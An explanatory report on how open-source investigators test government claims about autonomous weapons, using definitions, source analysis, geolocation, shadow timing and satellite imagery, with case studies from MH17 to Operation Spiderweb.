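# Verifying State Claims about Autonomous Weapons from Open Sources

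## What a claim of autonomy asserts and how open sources can test it

Autonomous weapons, once a person has switched them on, find and attack targets without any further human decision. Governments advertise such weapons, accuse their enemies of using them, or promise that their own forces always leave the decision to a human. Journalists, human rights groups and United Nations investigators check these statements through open-source investigation, which uses material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as posted video, commercial satellite images, published documents and photographs of wreckage. This method has a good record with weapons that are visible on camera. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, volunteers and the investigative group Bellingcat traced the movements of the Russian Buk launcher, as Matthews recounts in *Open-Source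 Actors and UK News Coverage of the War in Ukraine*.

Autonomy is hard to verify from open sources because it resides mostly in software. A photograph taken from the ground can show a Buk launcher, an armoured vehicle several metres long, but not the line in a settings file that may let a drone choose its own target. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, compares the problem with nuclear arms control, where inspectors know what the centrifuge cascades needed to enrich uranium look like. On some drones, autonomy may be "just a setting" on a machine that a human otherwise flies by remote control. Evidence that a weapon exists, or that it struck a certain building, can therefore be excellent even when there is almost no evidence about who or what chose the building.

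### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". To engage a target is to apply force to it. Many states share this definition.

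Sensors on the weapon measure heat, shape, movement, weight, sound or radio emissions in its surroundings. The weapon compares the measurement with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when and where.

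A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without artificial intelligence. Land mines meet it, as do certain loitering munitions (expendable armed drones that wait over an area and dive on a target) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC leaves out weapons whose software only navigates or only "locks on" to a target someone has already picked. The US Defense Department's definition has nearly the same wording, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can attack only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

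Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on target selection, the step at which a human or software chooses the particular truck, radar or person to attack.

### One attack run, five kinds of control

In a hypothetical attack, a crew sends a small drone with a camera, a warhead and an onboard computer to a road where three trucks are driving, and the drone destroys the middle one.

Under remote piloting, an operator some kilometres away watches the drone's video feed, chooses the target and steers the drone by radio, cable or satellite link until it hits. Software may steady the flight.

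With lock-on guidance, the operator flies most of the route, places a marker on the middle truck and hands control to the software. For the last few hundred metres, the software keeps the truck in the centre of the picture and steers towards it, even if jamming has cut the link. Just Security describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 as working roughly this way, with human operators doing most of the flying and giving up control only for the final dive. Because a human chose the truck, the weapon falls outside the ICRC's definition, even though a drone that flies on after losing its signal can look autonomous.

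A weapon can be autonomous even if a human supervises it. Suppose a drone's software scans a road, detects three trucks and proposes attacking the middle one. If the drone cannot attack until the operator approves, the human is *in* the loop. If it attacks unless the operator stops it, the human is *on* the loop. The two arrangements may differ by one line of code, but the second is an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense because it selects and attacks a target without anyone's approval. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in service have this kind of supervision.

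In the last version, the crew programs the drone with an area and a target profile for trucks, launches it and has no further role. The software finds the road, selects the truck that best fits the profile and steers the drone into a dive on it.

A bystander with a phone would film much the same few seconds in all five cases. One weapon may also be able to run in several of these modes, which makes it even harder to work out afterwards what happened. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. If both descriptions are right, the Altius is technically able to operate as an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. Taking one apart would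 reveal that capability, but not necessarily how its users run it.

### The Harpy, and why labels settle little

People can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous. The standard example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed in the 1980s. A crew fires it from a canister on land or on a ship. It then circles over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto an air-defence radar when it detects the radar's emissions. It circles for so long because radar crews often switch off their sets to avoid attracting such weapons, but eventually have to switch them on again.

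None of this is disputed, and IAI, the Harpy's maker, advertises it. Its sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), uses the phrase "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and its website adds that a crew can launch the Harpy without knowing beforehand where the target is. This separates the Harpy from an ordinary missile that a pilot fires at an enemy radar, because the Harpy's crew need not know that any radar is there. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* classes the ordinary missile as semi-autonomous, since the pilot has a particular radar in mind and believes it to be a legitimate target.

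Sources differ on whether the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts 2023) reports that experts widely consider it one, while Just Security says only that it "arguably" is. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* notes that people often cite the Harpy as fully autonomous, but it distinguishes such weapons from machines that learn and adapt, and finds no evidence of fully autonomous weapons that learn on any battlefield. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told the technology site The Verge in 2021 that the line between "autonomous" and "automated" has shifted over the decades. The same article, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a land mine would count as a killer robot under a loose enough definition.

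People disagree about whether the Harpy is autonomous partly because some reserve the word for machine learning, and the Harpy's method is decades old. The deeper disagreement is about what it means to select a target. The Harpy's crew chooses a class of object (enemy radars) and an area. If choosing the class is enough, a human selected the target, but if selection means picking a particular radar, the weapon did.

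The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" is ambiguous about whether a human or the machine selects the target. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, and whether a human could still be said to have selected each tank they hit. Under the ICRC's definition, the machine selects the target whenever a general profile triggers the strike, so both the Harpy and the land mine count as autonomous weapons.

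Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. An investigator has a similar reason to drop the label early, because "This country has autonomous weapons" may be true or false depending on the definition used. Evidence can count for or against a more specific claim about what a machine can do, such as "This drone can dive on a truck that no person has picked out."

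IAI sells the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). Janes quotes a company statement that operators can call off an attack at any stage. If we know only that an army owns Mini Harpys, we can therefore infer very little about who chooses their targets.

### Five claims, from easy to hard

A public statement about an autonomous weapon usually bundles together several assertions that need separate proof. In rough order of difficulty:

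1. The weapon exists.
2. Someone used it at this place and time.
3. It carries equipment able to recognise targets.
4. Its software can select and attack a target without a human.
5. It did so in this attack.

Open-source investigators routinely examine whether a weapon exists and whether it has been used. A parade, an export brochure or a clear photograph can establish that a weapon exists, although a mock-up can look real. Establishing use requires identifiable footage or debris, with a location and a date.

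To check a weapon's equipment, investigators open it and look for a camera or other seeker and for a processor fast enough to run recognition software, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small commercial AI computer. Kallenborn writes that finding such a chip is not conclusive, because a human may still approve every attack, but that finding none is strong evidence that the weapon lacks autonomous capabilities. That second inference works for drones that have to recognise a truck in a video, but it would fail for the Harpy, which needs only to detect a radar, and for any other weapon whose target can be detected by a simple signal. CNAS (2014), a publication of the Center for a New American Security, describes the technology behind the Harpy as not particularly sophisticated.

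To show what the software can do, someone has to recover and read it, or watch the weapon perform under conditions that rule out a hidden pilot. The software recovered after the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 is evidence of this kind, and so is a clue that Kallenborn rates highly, a drone with no apparent means of receiving commands. This clue is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone can also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates, in which case a human chose the target before launch. Kallenborn mentions pre-programmed routes as an explanation other than autonomy for large numbers of drones flying together, and investigators have to rule out the same explanation for a single drone without a receiver.

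The last claim is about an event, so testing it requires knowing which mode was active on the day, whether a link to an operator was working and whether anyone used it. A flight log might record these facts, but the drone's outward appearance will not show them.

The claims are listed in order of difficulty, and proving one does not prove the next. An army can own a weapon able to select its own targets and never use it that way. Nor does proof that a pilot flew one particular attack show what the software could have done. Most of the confusion in public debate comes from treating evidence for one claim as proof of a harder one. For example, after a UN panel remarked on how forces in Libya had programmed the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, journalists wrote headlines saying that a machine had hunted people on its own.

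### Who is speaking

Outsiders can see little of the decisive evidence about a weapon's autonomy, so much of what the public knows about it starts as someone's claim, and it matters who made that claim.

A state describing its own weapons usually has reasons to exaggerate their autonomy, which impresses rivals and helps sell the weapons. The technical details often come from the manufacturer, and Bode and Watts warn that the open data on loitering munitions draw on a narrow range of sources, many with a commercial interest. According to Just Security, contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. But a company can also have reason to play down autonomy, because it may want to promote the capability to generals and emphasize the human role to legislators. Bode and Watts found that most makers of loitering munitions state that a human stays in the loop, while some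 in the same industry hint that their products could attack without one.

A state at war can gain by calling its enemy's weapons autonomous if this makes them look reckless or unlawful, or so advanced that allies must send help. Ukrainian intelligence, for example, described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia fielded in February 2025, as autonomous. Ukraine's motive does not make the description wrong. The army under attack is also the most likely to have wreckage to examine, so the source with the strongest motive is often also the best informed.

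Governments may be tempted to understate autonomy in denials and reassurances. They may deny having the capability or using it, or promise in general terms that a human always decides. Such promises are hard to test because many different arrangements satisfy them. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack. In that sense, a human decides even when the crew enters a target profile for trucks and then leaves. A reassurance becomes meaningful when the government says whether the human decides to launch the weapon, approves the specific target, or merely chooses not to stop the attack.

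Knowing a speaker's motive helps predict which way a statement is likely to be biased, but it does not establish whether the statement is false. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, though with claims about autonomy that interest takes some care to identify. For example, when Anduril's chief executive says that an operator must approve each attack, he makes the company's weapons sound less autonomous, and so less impressive, but he also improves its reputation for restraint.

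### The rules of open-source investigation

The usual standard for checking such statements is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. OHCHR published the final version in 2022. The Protocol defines open-source information as whatever any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. That definition excludes private interviews. It also excludes a drone in a military laboratory until somebody publishes pictures or findings from it, which is a real handicap for investigators trying to establish what the software did.

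Open-source investigators include, according to Matthews, non-profit groups such as Bellingcat, Forensic Architecture and Airwars; the Russian-founded Conflict Intelligence Team; human rights organisations; and newsroom units such as the New York Times visual investigations team, set up in 2017. UN bodies use the same techniques. In a sample of 267 British news articles on the first six months of the full-scale war in Ukraine, 137 mentioned Bellingcat.

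Three of the Protocol's rules matter most for weapons. Investigators should corroborate an item with evidence from outside it, check that their sources are independent of one another, and look into each source's funding, affiliations and motives. A video's own caption therefore doesn't count as corroboration. A satellite image of the crossroads shown in the video can help confirm it through geolocation, which means finding where a picture was taken by matching its features with maps and other images. Independence matters because OHCHR lists circular reporting among the hazards of online material. Ten articles that repeat one manufacturer's brochure count as one source, and such repetition is common in the literature on autonomous weapons.

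Investigators keep an untouched copy of each file and work only on duplicates. They also record a hash value, a string of characters computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters it. They document the chain of custody by recording who has held each item, when, and what they did to it. For a circuit board pulled from a crashed drone, this record connects the board in the photograph to the drone.

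OHCHR tells investigators to work with several hypotheses at once, avoid overstating their conclusions and report the gaps and uncertainties that could affect a finding. For a drone strike, the hypotheses are the five kinds of control described above, and a careful finding names those that the evidence has not excluded. A video may support no more than a finding such as "The footage shows this type of drone hitting a truck at this junction on this morning; it is consistent with a remote pilot, with lock-on guidance and with autonomous target selection."

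## Photographs and video

An investigator has to establish the place, the time and the weapon to say that a particular type of drone hit a truck at a particular junction on a particular morning. Each needs its own method, and an investigator may establish one but not the others.

### Finding the place

Geolocation starts with a list of everything in the picture that would also appear on a map. In *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans*, Jarvis and Taylor work through a difficult case, a 38-second video that the Russian defence ministry posted on 4 March 2022. The ministry said the crew of an Inokhodets, a large armed drone also known as the Orion, had destroyed a command post of Ukraine's Aidar battalion in the Donetsk region. Much of the footage was grainy black-and-white thermal imagery.

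The two investigators ran the video's thumbnails through a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, and found none from before 4 March. They listed the fixed features: a river narrower than a house, a straight road that the river runs up to, an unusual pattern of dirt tracks, and a few distinctive buildings in a thinly populated area. An arrow on the drone's display kept the same angle to the landscape from frame to frame. The investigators guessed that it pointed north and rotated the frames to match a map.

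That still left all of eastern Ukraine to search. They extracted every river in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and laid a grid over the area so that helpers on Twitter could divide up the squares. They followed the rivers to Starohnativka, in the Donetsk region, where all the features matched and the arrow did point north.

Investigators can use sightlines to work out where a camera on the ground was. If a water tower in the picture stands exactly in front of a particular building, the camera must have been somewhere on the straight line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

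### Finding the time

The upload time gives the latest possible time for a video, and changes in the landscape can give the earliest. In Starohnativka, Google Earth satellite images showed that the roof of one house was extended between August and October 2020. The extended roof appears in the drone video, so the strike happened after August 2020. Jarvis and Taylor then searched social media and found reports of fighting inside the village from about 21 February 2022. Pro-Russian forces captured it on 25 or 26 February and are unlikely to have bombed it afterwards. That leaves a window of less than a week, which Jarvis and Taylor rate as low-confidence because the free satellite images from those days were too coarse to show the damage.

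Sunlight can narrow the window to an hour or so. If an upright object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $L$ on flat ground, the sun's elevation $a$ above the horizon follows from

$$\tan a = \frac{h}{L}$$

The elevation also depends on the latitude $\varphi$, on the sun's declination $\delta$ (its angle north or south of the equator, which depends on the date) and on the hour angle $H$, which grows by 15 degrees for every hour before or after the sun's highest point:

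$$\sin a = \sin\varphi \sin\delta + \cos\varphi \cos\delta \cos H$$

Suppose that a 4-metre lamp post in Minab, a city in southern Iran, casts a 4-metre shadow on 28 February. Then $\tan a = 1$ and the sun stands at 45 degrees. Minab lies at about 27.1 degrees north, and the declination on that date is about −8 degrees. Solving for the hour angle gives

$$\cos H = \frac{0.707 + 0.063}{0.882} \approx 0.874$$

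so $H$ is about 29 degrees, or 1 hour 56 minutes. The sun is highest over Minab at about 11:54 that day, which puts the picture at either 9:58 or 13:50. The direction of the shadow decides between them. In the morning the sun is in the south-east and the shadow points north-west; in the afternoon it points north-east.

A 10 percent error in the shadow's length would move the estimated time by about twenty minutes. Direction is often easier to use than length because it requires only a map and a straight edge, with no need to know any heights. Around 13:50 the shadow in this example turns by about 17 degrees an hour, so an analyst who can read its direction to within 8 degrees either way can narrow the time to a window of about an hour. Free programs such as SunCalc do the trigonometry.

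Shadows give the time of day only if the date is known. The sun takes almost the same path across the sky twice a year, so a photograph from mid-October shows much the same shadows as one from the end of February. Weather records can help investigators choose between dates. Neither shadows nor weather helped with the Starohnativka video.

### Identifying the weapon

Investigators identify a weapon by comparing its shape, markings and behaviour with reference pictures. For small drones, the text and symbols on the pilot's screen are often more useful than the landscape below. Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* gives the example of a Ukrainian picture of destroyed tanks with "7.0x" in a box at the edge. Of the Mavic drones made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI, only the Mavic 3 could zoom that far. A warning that the drone's underside light is on can also indicate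 that it is being used to drop explosives, because popular add-on release devices work through the light switch.

Identifying a drone in a video does not show that it fired. Jarvis and Taylor compared the Starohnativka footage with an earlier Russian demonstration video of the Inokhodets. In the demonstration, the missile either stays near the centre of the frame or curves sharply towards it, as expected if the filming drone had launched it. In the Starohnativka footage, the projectile enters at the upper right and flies straight. The drone may only have been filming while something else fired. The video therefore confirmed a strike at an identifiable place but left the ministry's claim about the drone in doubt.

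### Flight MH17, Kabul and the Hwasong-17

Investigators have used the same methods against more consequential official claims. After flight MH17 was lost with all 298 people aboard on 17 July 2014, the Ukrainian government published a video of a Buk launcher on a lorry with one missile missing. At a briefing four days after the crash, the Russian defence ministry said the video came from Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited a roadside billboard as proof. Volunteers matched the billboard, overhead wires and buildings to a road in Luhansk, which pro-Russian separatists held. Other pictures placed a Buk along a route through separatist territory on the day of the crash. According to Matthews, this crowdsourced work gave Ukraine a credible, externally checked alternative to Russia's account.

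The Dutch-led criminal investigation later reached the same conclusion about the launcher and traced it to a Russian air-defence brigade. Russia has continued to deny involvement, and in 2018 its defence ministry said the videos were forgeries. In 2022 a Dutch court tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder for their part in deploying the Buk. The court could not establish who had fired the missile or on whose order. Even with a launcher the size of a bus and years of police work, the evidence about the weapon was far better than that about the decision to fire.

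In Kabul, the dispute was over whether the military had correctly identified its target. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota. The military said that it had removed an imminent threat from the local branch of Islamic State, and that large secondary explosions pointed to explosives in the car. The New York Times obtained security-camera footage from the office of an aid group that employed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi. It showed Ahmadi and colleagues loading containers of water. Weapons experts who studied pictures of the courtyard found no sign of a second large blast. A week after the newspaper published its findings, the Pentagon called the strike, which had killed ten civilians, a mistake. The news agency AP (2026) notes that the department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

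American crews watched a Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours before striking it with a drone in August 2021. The people who chose the target had plenty of time and a good camera, but they misread what they saw. A bad choice of target is therefore poor evidence that a machine chose it.

The day after a launch on 24 March 2022, North Korean state television showed Kim Jong Un presiding over what it called the first successful flight of the Hwasong-17, a very large new intercontinental missile. The specialist news site NK News noticed that light and shadows in parts of the film did not fit the time of the launch. On 29 March, South Korea's defence ministry told parliament that the shadows matched a time between 8 and 10 a.m., but the missile had flown in the afternoon. It added that the film showed a clear sky, although the day of the launch had been mostly cloudy. The ministry concluded that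 North Korea had fired an older Hwasong-15 and mixed in footage of a failed Hwasong-17 launch from 16 March.

North Korea did not withdraw its claim. The shadows are strong evidence that some of the footage came from another occasion, but they cannot show which missile flew on the afternoon of 24 March. To identify the missile, the ministry relied on its own tracking data, such as how long the engines burned, which outsiders could not check.

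### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an explosion destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, which stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran blamed the United States. Foreign investigators could not get in, and Amnesty International could not independently corroborate the number of dead (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). AP reports that the monitoring group Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children.

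At first, neither Israeli nor US officials accepted responsibility. An Israeli military spokesman said he was not aware of any Israeli operation in the area, according to NPR's *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* (2026). On 4 March Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that the military was investigating and that it never targeted civilians. Three days later President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran", and said that Iranian munitions were very inaccurate.

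On 8 March the Iranian news agency Mehr released a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Bellingcat was the first to geolocate it. Brumfiel (2026), in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, used the sign at the entrance of a clinic inside the compound to help confirm that the video was filmed from a building site across the street. Frankel, reporting for AP, matched a flat-roofed building and power lines in the video to satellite images. These local details also made it less likely that the video was an AI-generated fake.

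Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar at Middlebury College, told Brumfiel that the missile looked consistent with an American Tomahawk and unlike any known Iranian design. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat also identified it as a Tomahawk. The United States is the only party to the war known to have them, and its top general had already said publicly that the navy had opened the campaign with Tomahawks. On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might also have Tomahawks. No US official has produced evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

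The Mehr video shows the missile striking the clinic, not the school, though smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. It is good evidence that the United States attacked the compound. Linking the same attack to the school took more work, much of it on two further videos that Iran's foreign ministry released.

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* traced one of the two videos to an electricity substation about 2.5 kilometres from the base. It shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds, the fourth in the area around the school. Bellingcat could not tell whether that missile hit the school or a Revolutionary Guard building, also damaged, only about 100 metres away. The other video shows three Tomahawks striking the clinic and two buildings in the base.

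Shadows helped to put the events in order. They date the long-distance video to between 10:30 and 11:30, and the Mehr video, which shows one of the same impacts as the three-Tomahawk video, to between 13:30 and 14:30. Footage of the smouldering school, posted on the messaging service Telegram, has shadows from about the same time as the long-distance video, so the school was in ruins before the attack that Mehr filmed. This fits a satellite image cited by Al Jazeera (2026) showing the building still intact at 10:23. The shadows suggest that the clinic may have been hit at least two hours after the school, rather than shortly after it, as Brumfiel had at first thought.

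Together, this evidence indicates that the school was destroyed during a precise American attack on the buildings next to it. That makes Trump's account very unlikely, though none of the videos clearly shows a Tomahawk entering the school. Iran also chose which footage to release, and its foreign ministry did not answer when Bellingcat asked whether a longer version existed.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had also found the United States responsible. Officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that still labelled the school a military building. The building had once been part of the base, and satellite images show that a fence had separated it by 2016. An official told AP that an American analyst had recognised it as a school as much as seven years before the strike, but the people preparing the targets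 did not know.

The administration's public position barely changed. On 8 May Trump said the strike was still "under study", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says deadly strike on Iranian elementary school still 'under study'* (2026). In late June he said, "I don't think it was us." In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

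Accounts conflict on whether AI contributed to the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was the probable explanation. By September, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, had relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Both accounts rely on officials' descriptions of an unpublished inquiry. Footage cannot show which is right, because a Tomahawk looks the same in flight however its target coordinates were chosen. Even heavy use of AI in preparing the target list would not make the missile an autonomous weapon, because it went where its users had sent it.

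### A red square around a truck

Video from an attacking drone shows the target from the weapon's point of view. On 16 April 2026 the Azov Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard posted footage of a Hornet drone striking a Russian truck. A red square surrounds the truck before the drone hits it. FRANCE 24's Observers, a team that checks images from the public, examined this and other Hornet videos in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, available on Modern Ghana.

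The Hornet is a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan, a 4.5-kilogram payload and a range of more than 100 kilometres. It costs about $6,000. Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, developed it. In most of the videos, the drone flies along a road, a square appears around a vehicle, and the drone dives.

The square could mean at least three things. The operator may have placed it on the truck so that lock-on guidance would follow the truck, recognition software may have drawn it as a suggestion for the operator to approve, or the software may have drawn it and started the dive on its own. The Hornet would be an autonomous weapon only in the third case.

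Squares of this kind do not require machine learning, let alone autonomy. A white box also surrounds the target in the demonstration video of the Inokhodets, a drone that the Russian ministry describes as having a crew. Bellingcat's January 2024 guide to drone displays treats the absence of a tracking crosshair as one sign of a first-person-view drone, a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot flies by hand using video goggles. A square is correspondingly good evidence that software is following the target, but weak evidence about who picked the target, because a person can tell software what to follow. The guide says only that first-person-view drones usually lack tracking software, and a missing crosshair may be weaker evidence of hand-flying now than it was then.

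The captions on the Hornet footage differ on who was in control. Azov's own post credits "Strike UAV pilots" with the attacks on Russian supply lines. The caption in the Observers' article says AI pilots the drone, but the article itself says AI's role in the decision to strike is very difficult to establish. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told the team that the Hornet can select a target independently, even without a connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer would not comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

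Some details in a longer recording would help to separate the possibilities. Squares around several vehicles at once, each with a label such as "truck" and a percentage, would show that recognition software was running. A cursor moving to one of them would suggest that a person chose the target. The time between the square appearing and the dive may also help, although reaction times need careful interpretation.

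Armies rarely publish recordings of that kind. A unit that wants to show a successful hit has no reason to include the minutes of searching beforehand, and it has good reason to hide the controls from the enemy. If an editor starts the clip with the square already on the truck, viewers cannot see the target being chosen. The 38-second Starohnativka video consisted of four or five separate pieces, one of them apparently sped up. Even an uncut recording from the drone's camera might not show the choice, because an operator can approve an attack by pressing a button that leaves no mark on the picture.

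Published attack footage is also a biased sample. A drone that blows itself up has to transmit its video before impact, so each clip from its own camera comes from an attack in which the video link worked for most of the flight. Someone could have been watching, although a working video link does not prove that the drone could receive commands. Autonomy matters most when jamming has cut the drone off completely and the software alone decides what, if anything, to attack. Those attacks leave no video unless another aircraft films them. Even a hundred clips that appear to show a pilot in control would therefore be weak evidence of what the same drones do once they lose contact.

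The Hornet videos leave no serious doubt that the drone exists and that Ukrainian units use it far behind Russian lines. In nine of the 13 strike videos that the Observers analysed, the drone hit its target more than 80 kilometres from the front. The red square supports the claim that the drone carries equipment that can follow a vehicle and possibly recognise one. The footage is only suggestive evidence that the software can choose a truck without a person, and almost no evidence that it did so on 16 April.

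A complete recording of the operator's screen and commands, from launch to impact, could answer that last question, but the army that flew the drone would have to release it. The Pentagon did not publish its video of the Kabul strike until January 2022, after it had admitted the strike was a mistake and the New York Times had sued for the footage.

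## Satellite images

Armies choose which attack videos to publish, but they have much less control over what satellites photograph. Anyone with enough money can order a picture of a Siberian airfield from a commercial operator, unless the operator or its government withholds it. These pictures are often the best public evidence of what an attack destroyed.

### What satellites can see

The resolution of an optical satellite image is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers, which is about 30 centimetres for the sharpest commercial satellites. At that resolution, a Tu-95, a Russian bomber nearly 50 metres long, measures about 160 pixels from nose to tail, and an analyst can see whether it has lost a wing. At 3 metres per pixel it measures about 16 pixels, which is enough to count bombers but often too little to judge their condition. A quadcopter 40 centimetres across covers only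 a pixel or two even at 30 centimetres per pixel.

Satellites that record fine detail cover a narrow strip of ground, so their operators have to point them at particular places. Planet Labs runs a large fleet of small satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day, at roughly 3 metres per pixel. Clouds block the view of the ground for both types of satellite.

Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from a long stretch of the satellite's path to produce images as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. Metal aircraft stand out brightly, but soot and paint hardly show, so a scorched bomber can look much like an intact one.

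To assess an attack, an analyst takes the last clear image from before it and the first from after it, lines them up on fixed features such as runways, and looks for differences. Whatever caused a difference happened between the two dates, which can be far apart. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* includes Maxar images of Russia's Belaya air base from 22 May and 4 June 2025. Based on these images alone, the aircraft there could have burnt at any time in those 13 days, but videos of smoke rising from the base on 1 June tie the damage to that day.

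### Operation Spiderweb: how many aircraft?

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. The drones took off from the lorries close to the airfields after the roofs were opened remotely. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU's later statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, said that the drones had hit 41 aircraft, most of which were destroyed beyond repair, and that some drones had used AI after losing their signal.

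Analysts could test the number using satellite images. In *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), a detailed public count, the defence-intelligence company Janes matched aircraft in the attack videos with aircraft in satellite images from before and after. It concluded that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft: seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. They had damaged two more and possibly another eight. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, also put the likely number destroyed at 12. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, listed the same 11 bombers. Reuters' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025) reported that American officials estimated the raid had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten.

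The agreement between the estimates is a little weaker as evidence than it seems, because analysts relied on pictures from the same few companies, and Kristensen and colleagues cite Janes in their passage on the Tu-95s. But the American officials presumably had government sources as well, and their figure is close to the others.

The gap between 12 and 41 arises partly because an aircraft can be hit without being destroyed. Each drone carried 1.6 kilograms of explosive, which can wreck a bomber if it ignites the fuel but may otherwise do limited damage. Some videos show drones landing on aircraft but no explosion, and TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) raises the possibility that some failed to detonate. Even if all eight of Janes' doubtful cases were real damage, the total would be 22. CyberBoroshno, a Ukrainian group that worked from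 video, also counted 22, according to The Insider. Both counts leave 19 of the 41 aircraft unaccounted for. The SBU's list of types hit includes the Tu-160, a large supersonic bomber, but Liang found no evidence in images or video that the raid had destroyed any.

Some damage is too small to see from orbit. A Planet image of the Dyagilevo base on 2 June showed no obvious harm to any aircraft, yet the SBU's footage shows drones striking several Tu-22M3s there. TWZ notes that shrapnel can damage an aircraft's thin skin without leaving marks visible to a satellite. An image with no visible damage is therefore good evidence that no bomber burnt out, but it only weakly supports a claim that they can all fly.

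Cloud also delayed the clearest optical images, so radar images came first. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* reported that Chris Biggers, a geospatial consultant, used them to identify three destroyed Tu-95s and a damaged one at Belaya. He also identified one destroyed Tu-22M3 and what appeared to be three more, destroyed or heavily damaged. Optical images from 4 June showed the wrecks of three Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s, so his reading of the radar images was nearly right.

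By then Russian crews were clearing up. At Olenya, in the far north-west, they had removed the remains of one Tu-95, leaving a burn mark on the tarmac. At Belaya, one Tu-95 looked burnt just after the raid but undamaged by 4 June. Researchers at the Telegram channel Oko Hora thought that Russia had either cleaned it or replaced it with another. On this basis, *Operation Spider's Web*, by the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, counts four Tu-95s lost at Belaya instead of three, which brings its total for the two bases to 13. Some social media users said that Russia was also putting decoys where wrecks had stood. Some observers mistook tyres for scorch marks and so counted damage that was not there. Russian crews lay tyres on the wings of parked aircraft to confuse incoming weapons that compare the target's image with a stored picture.

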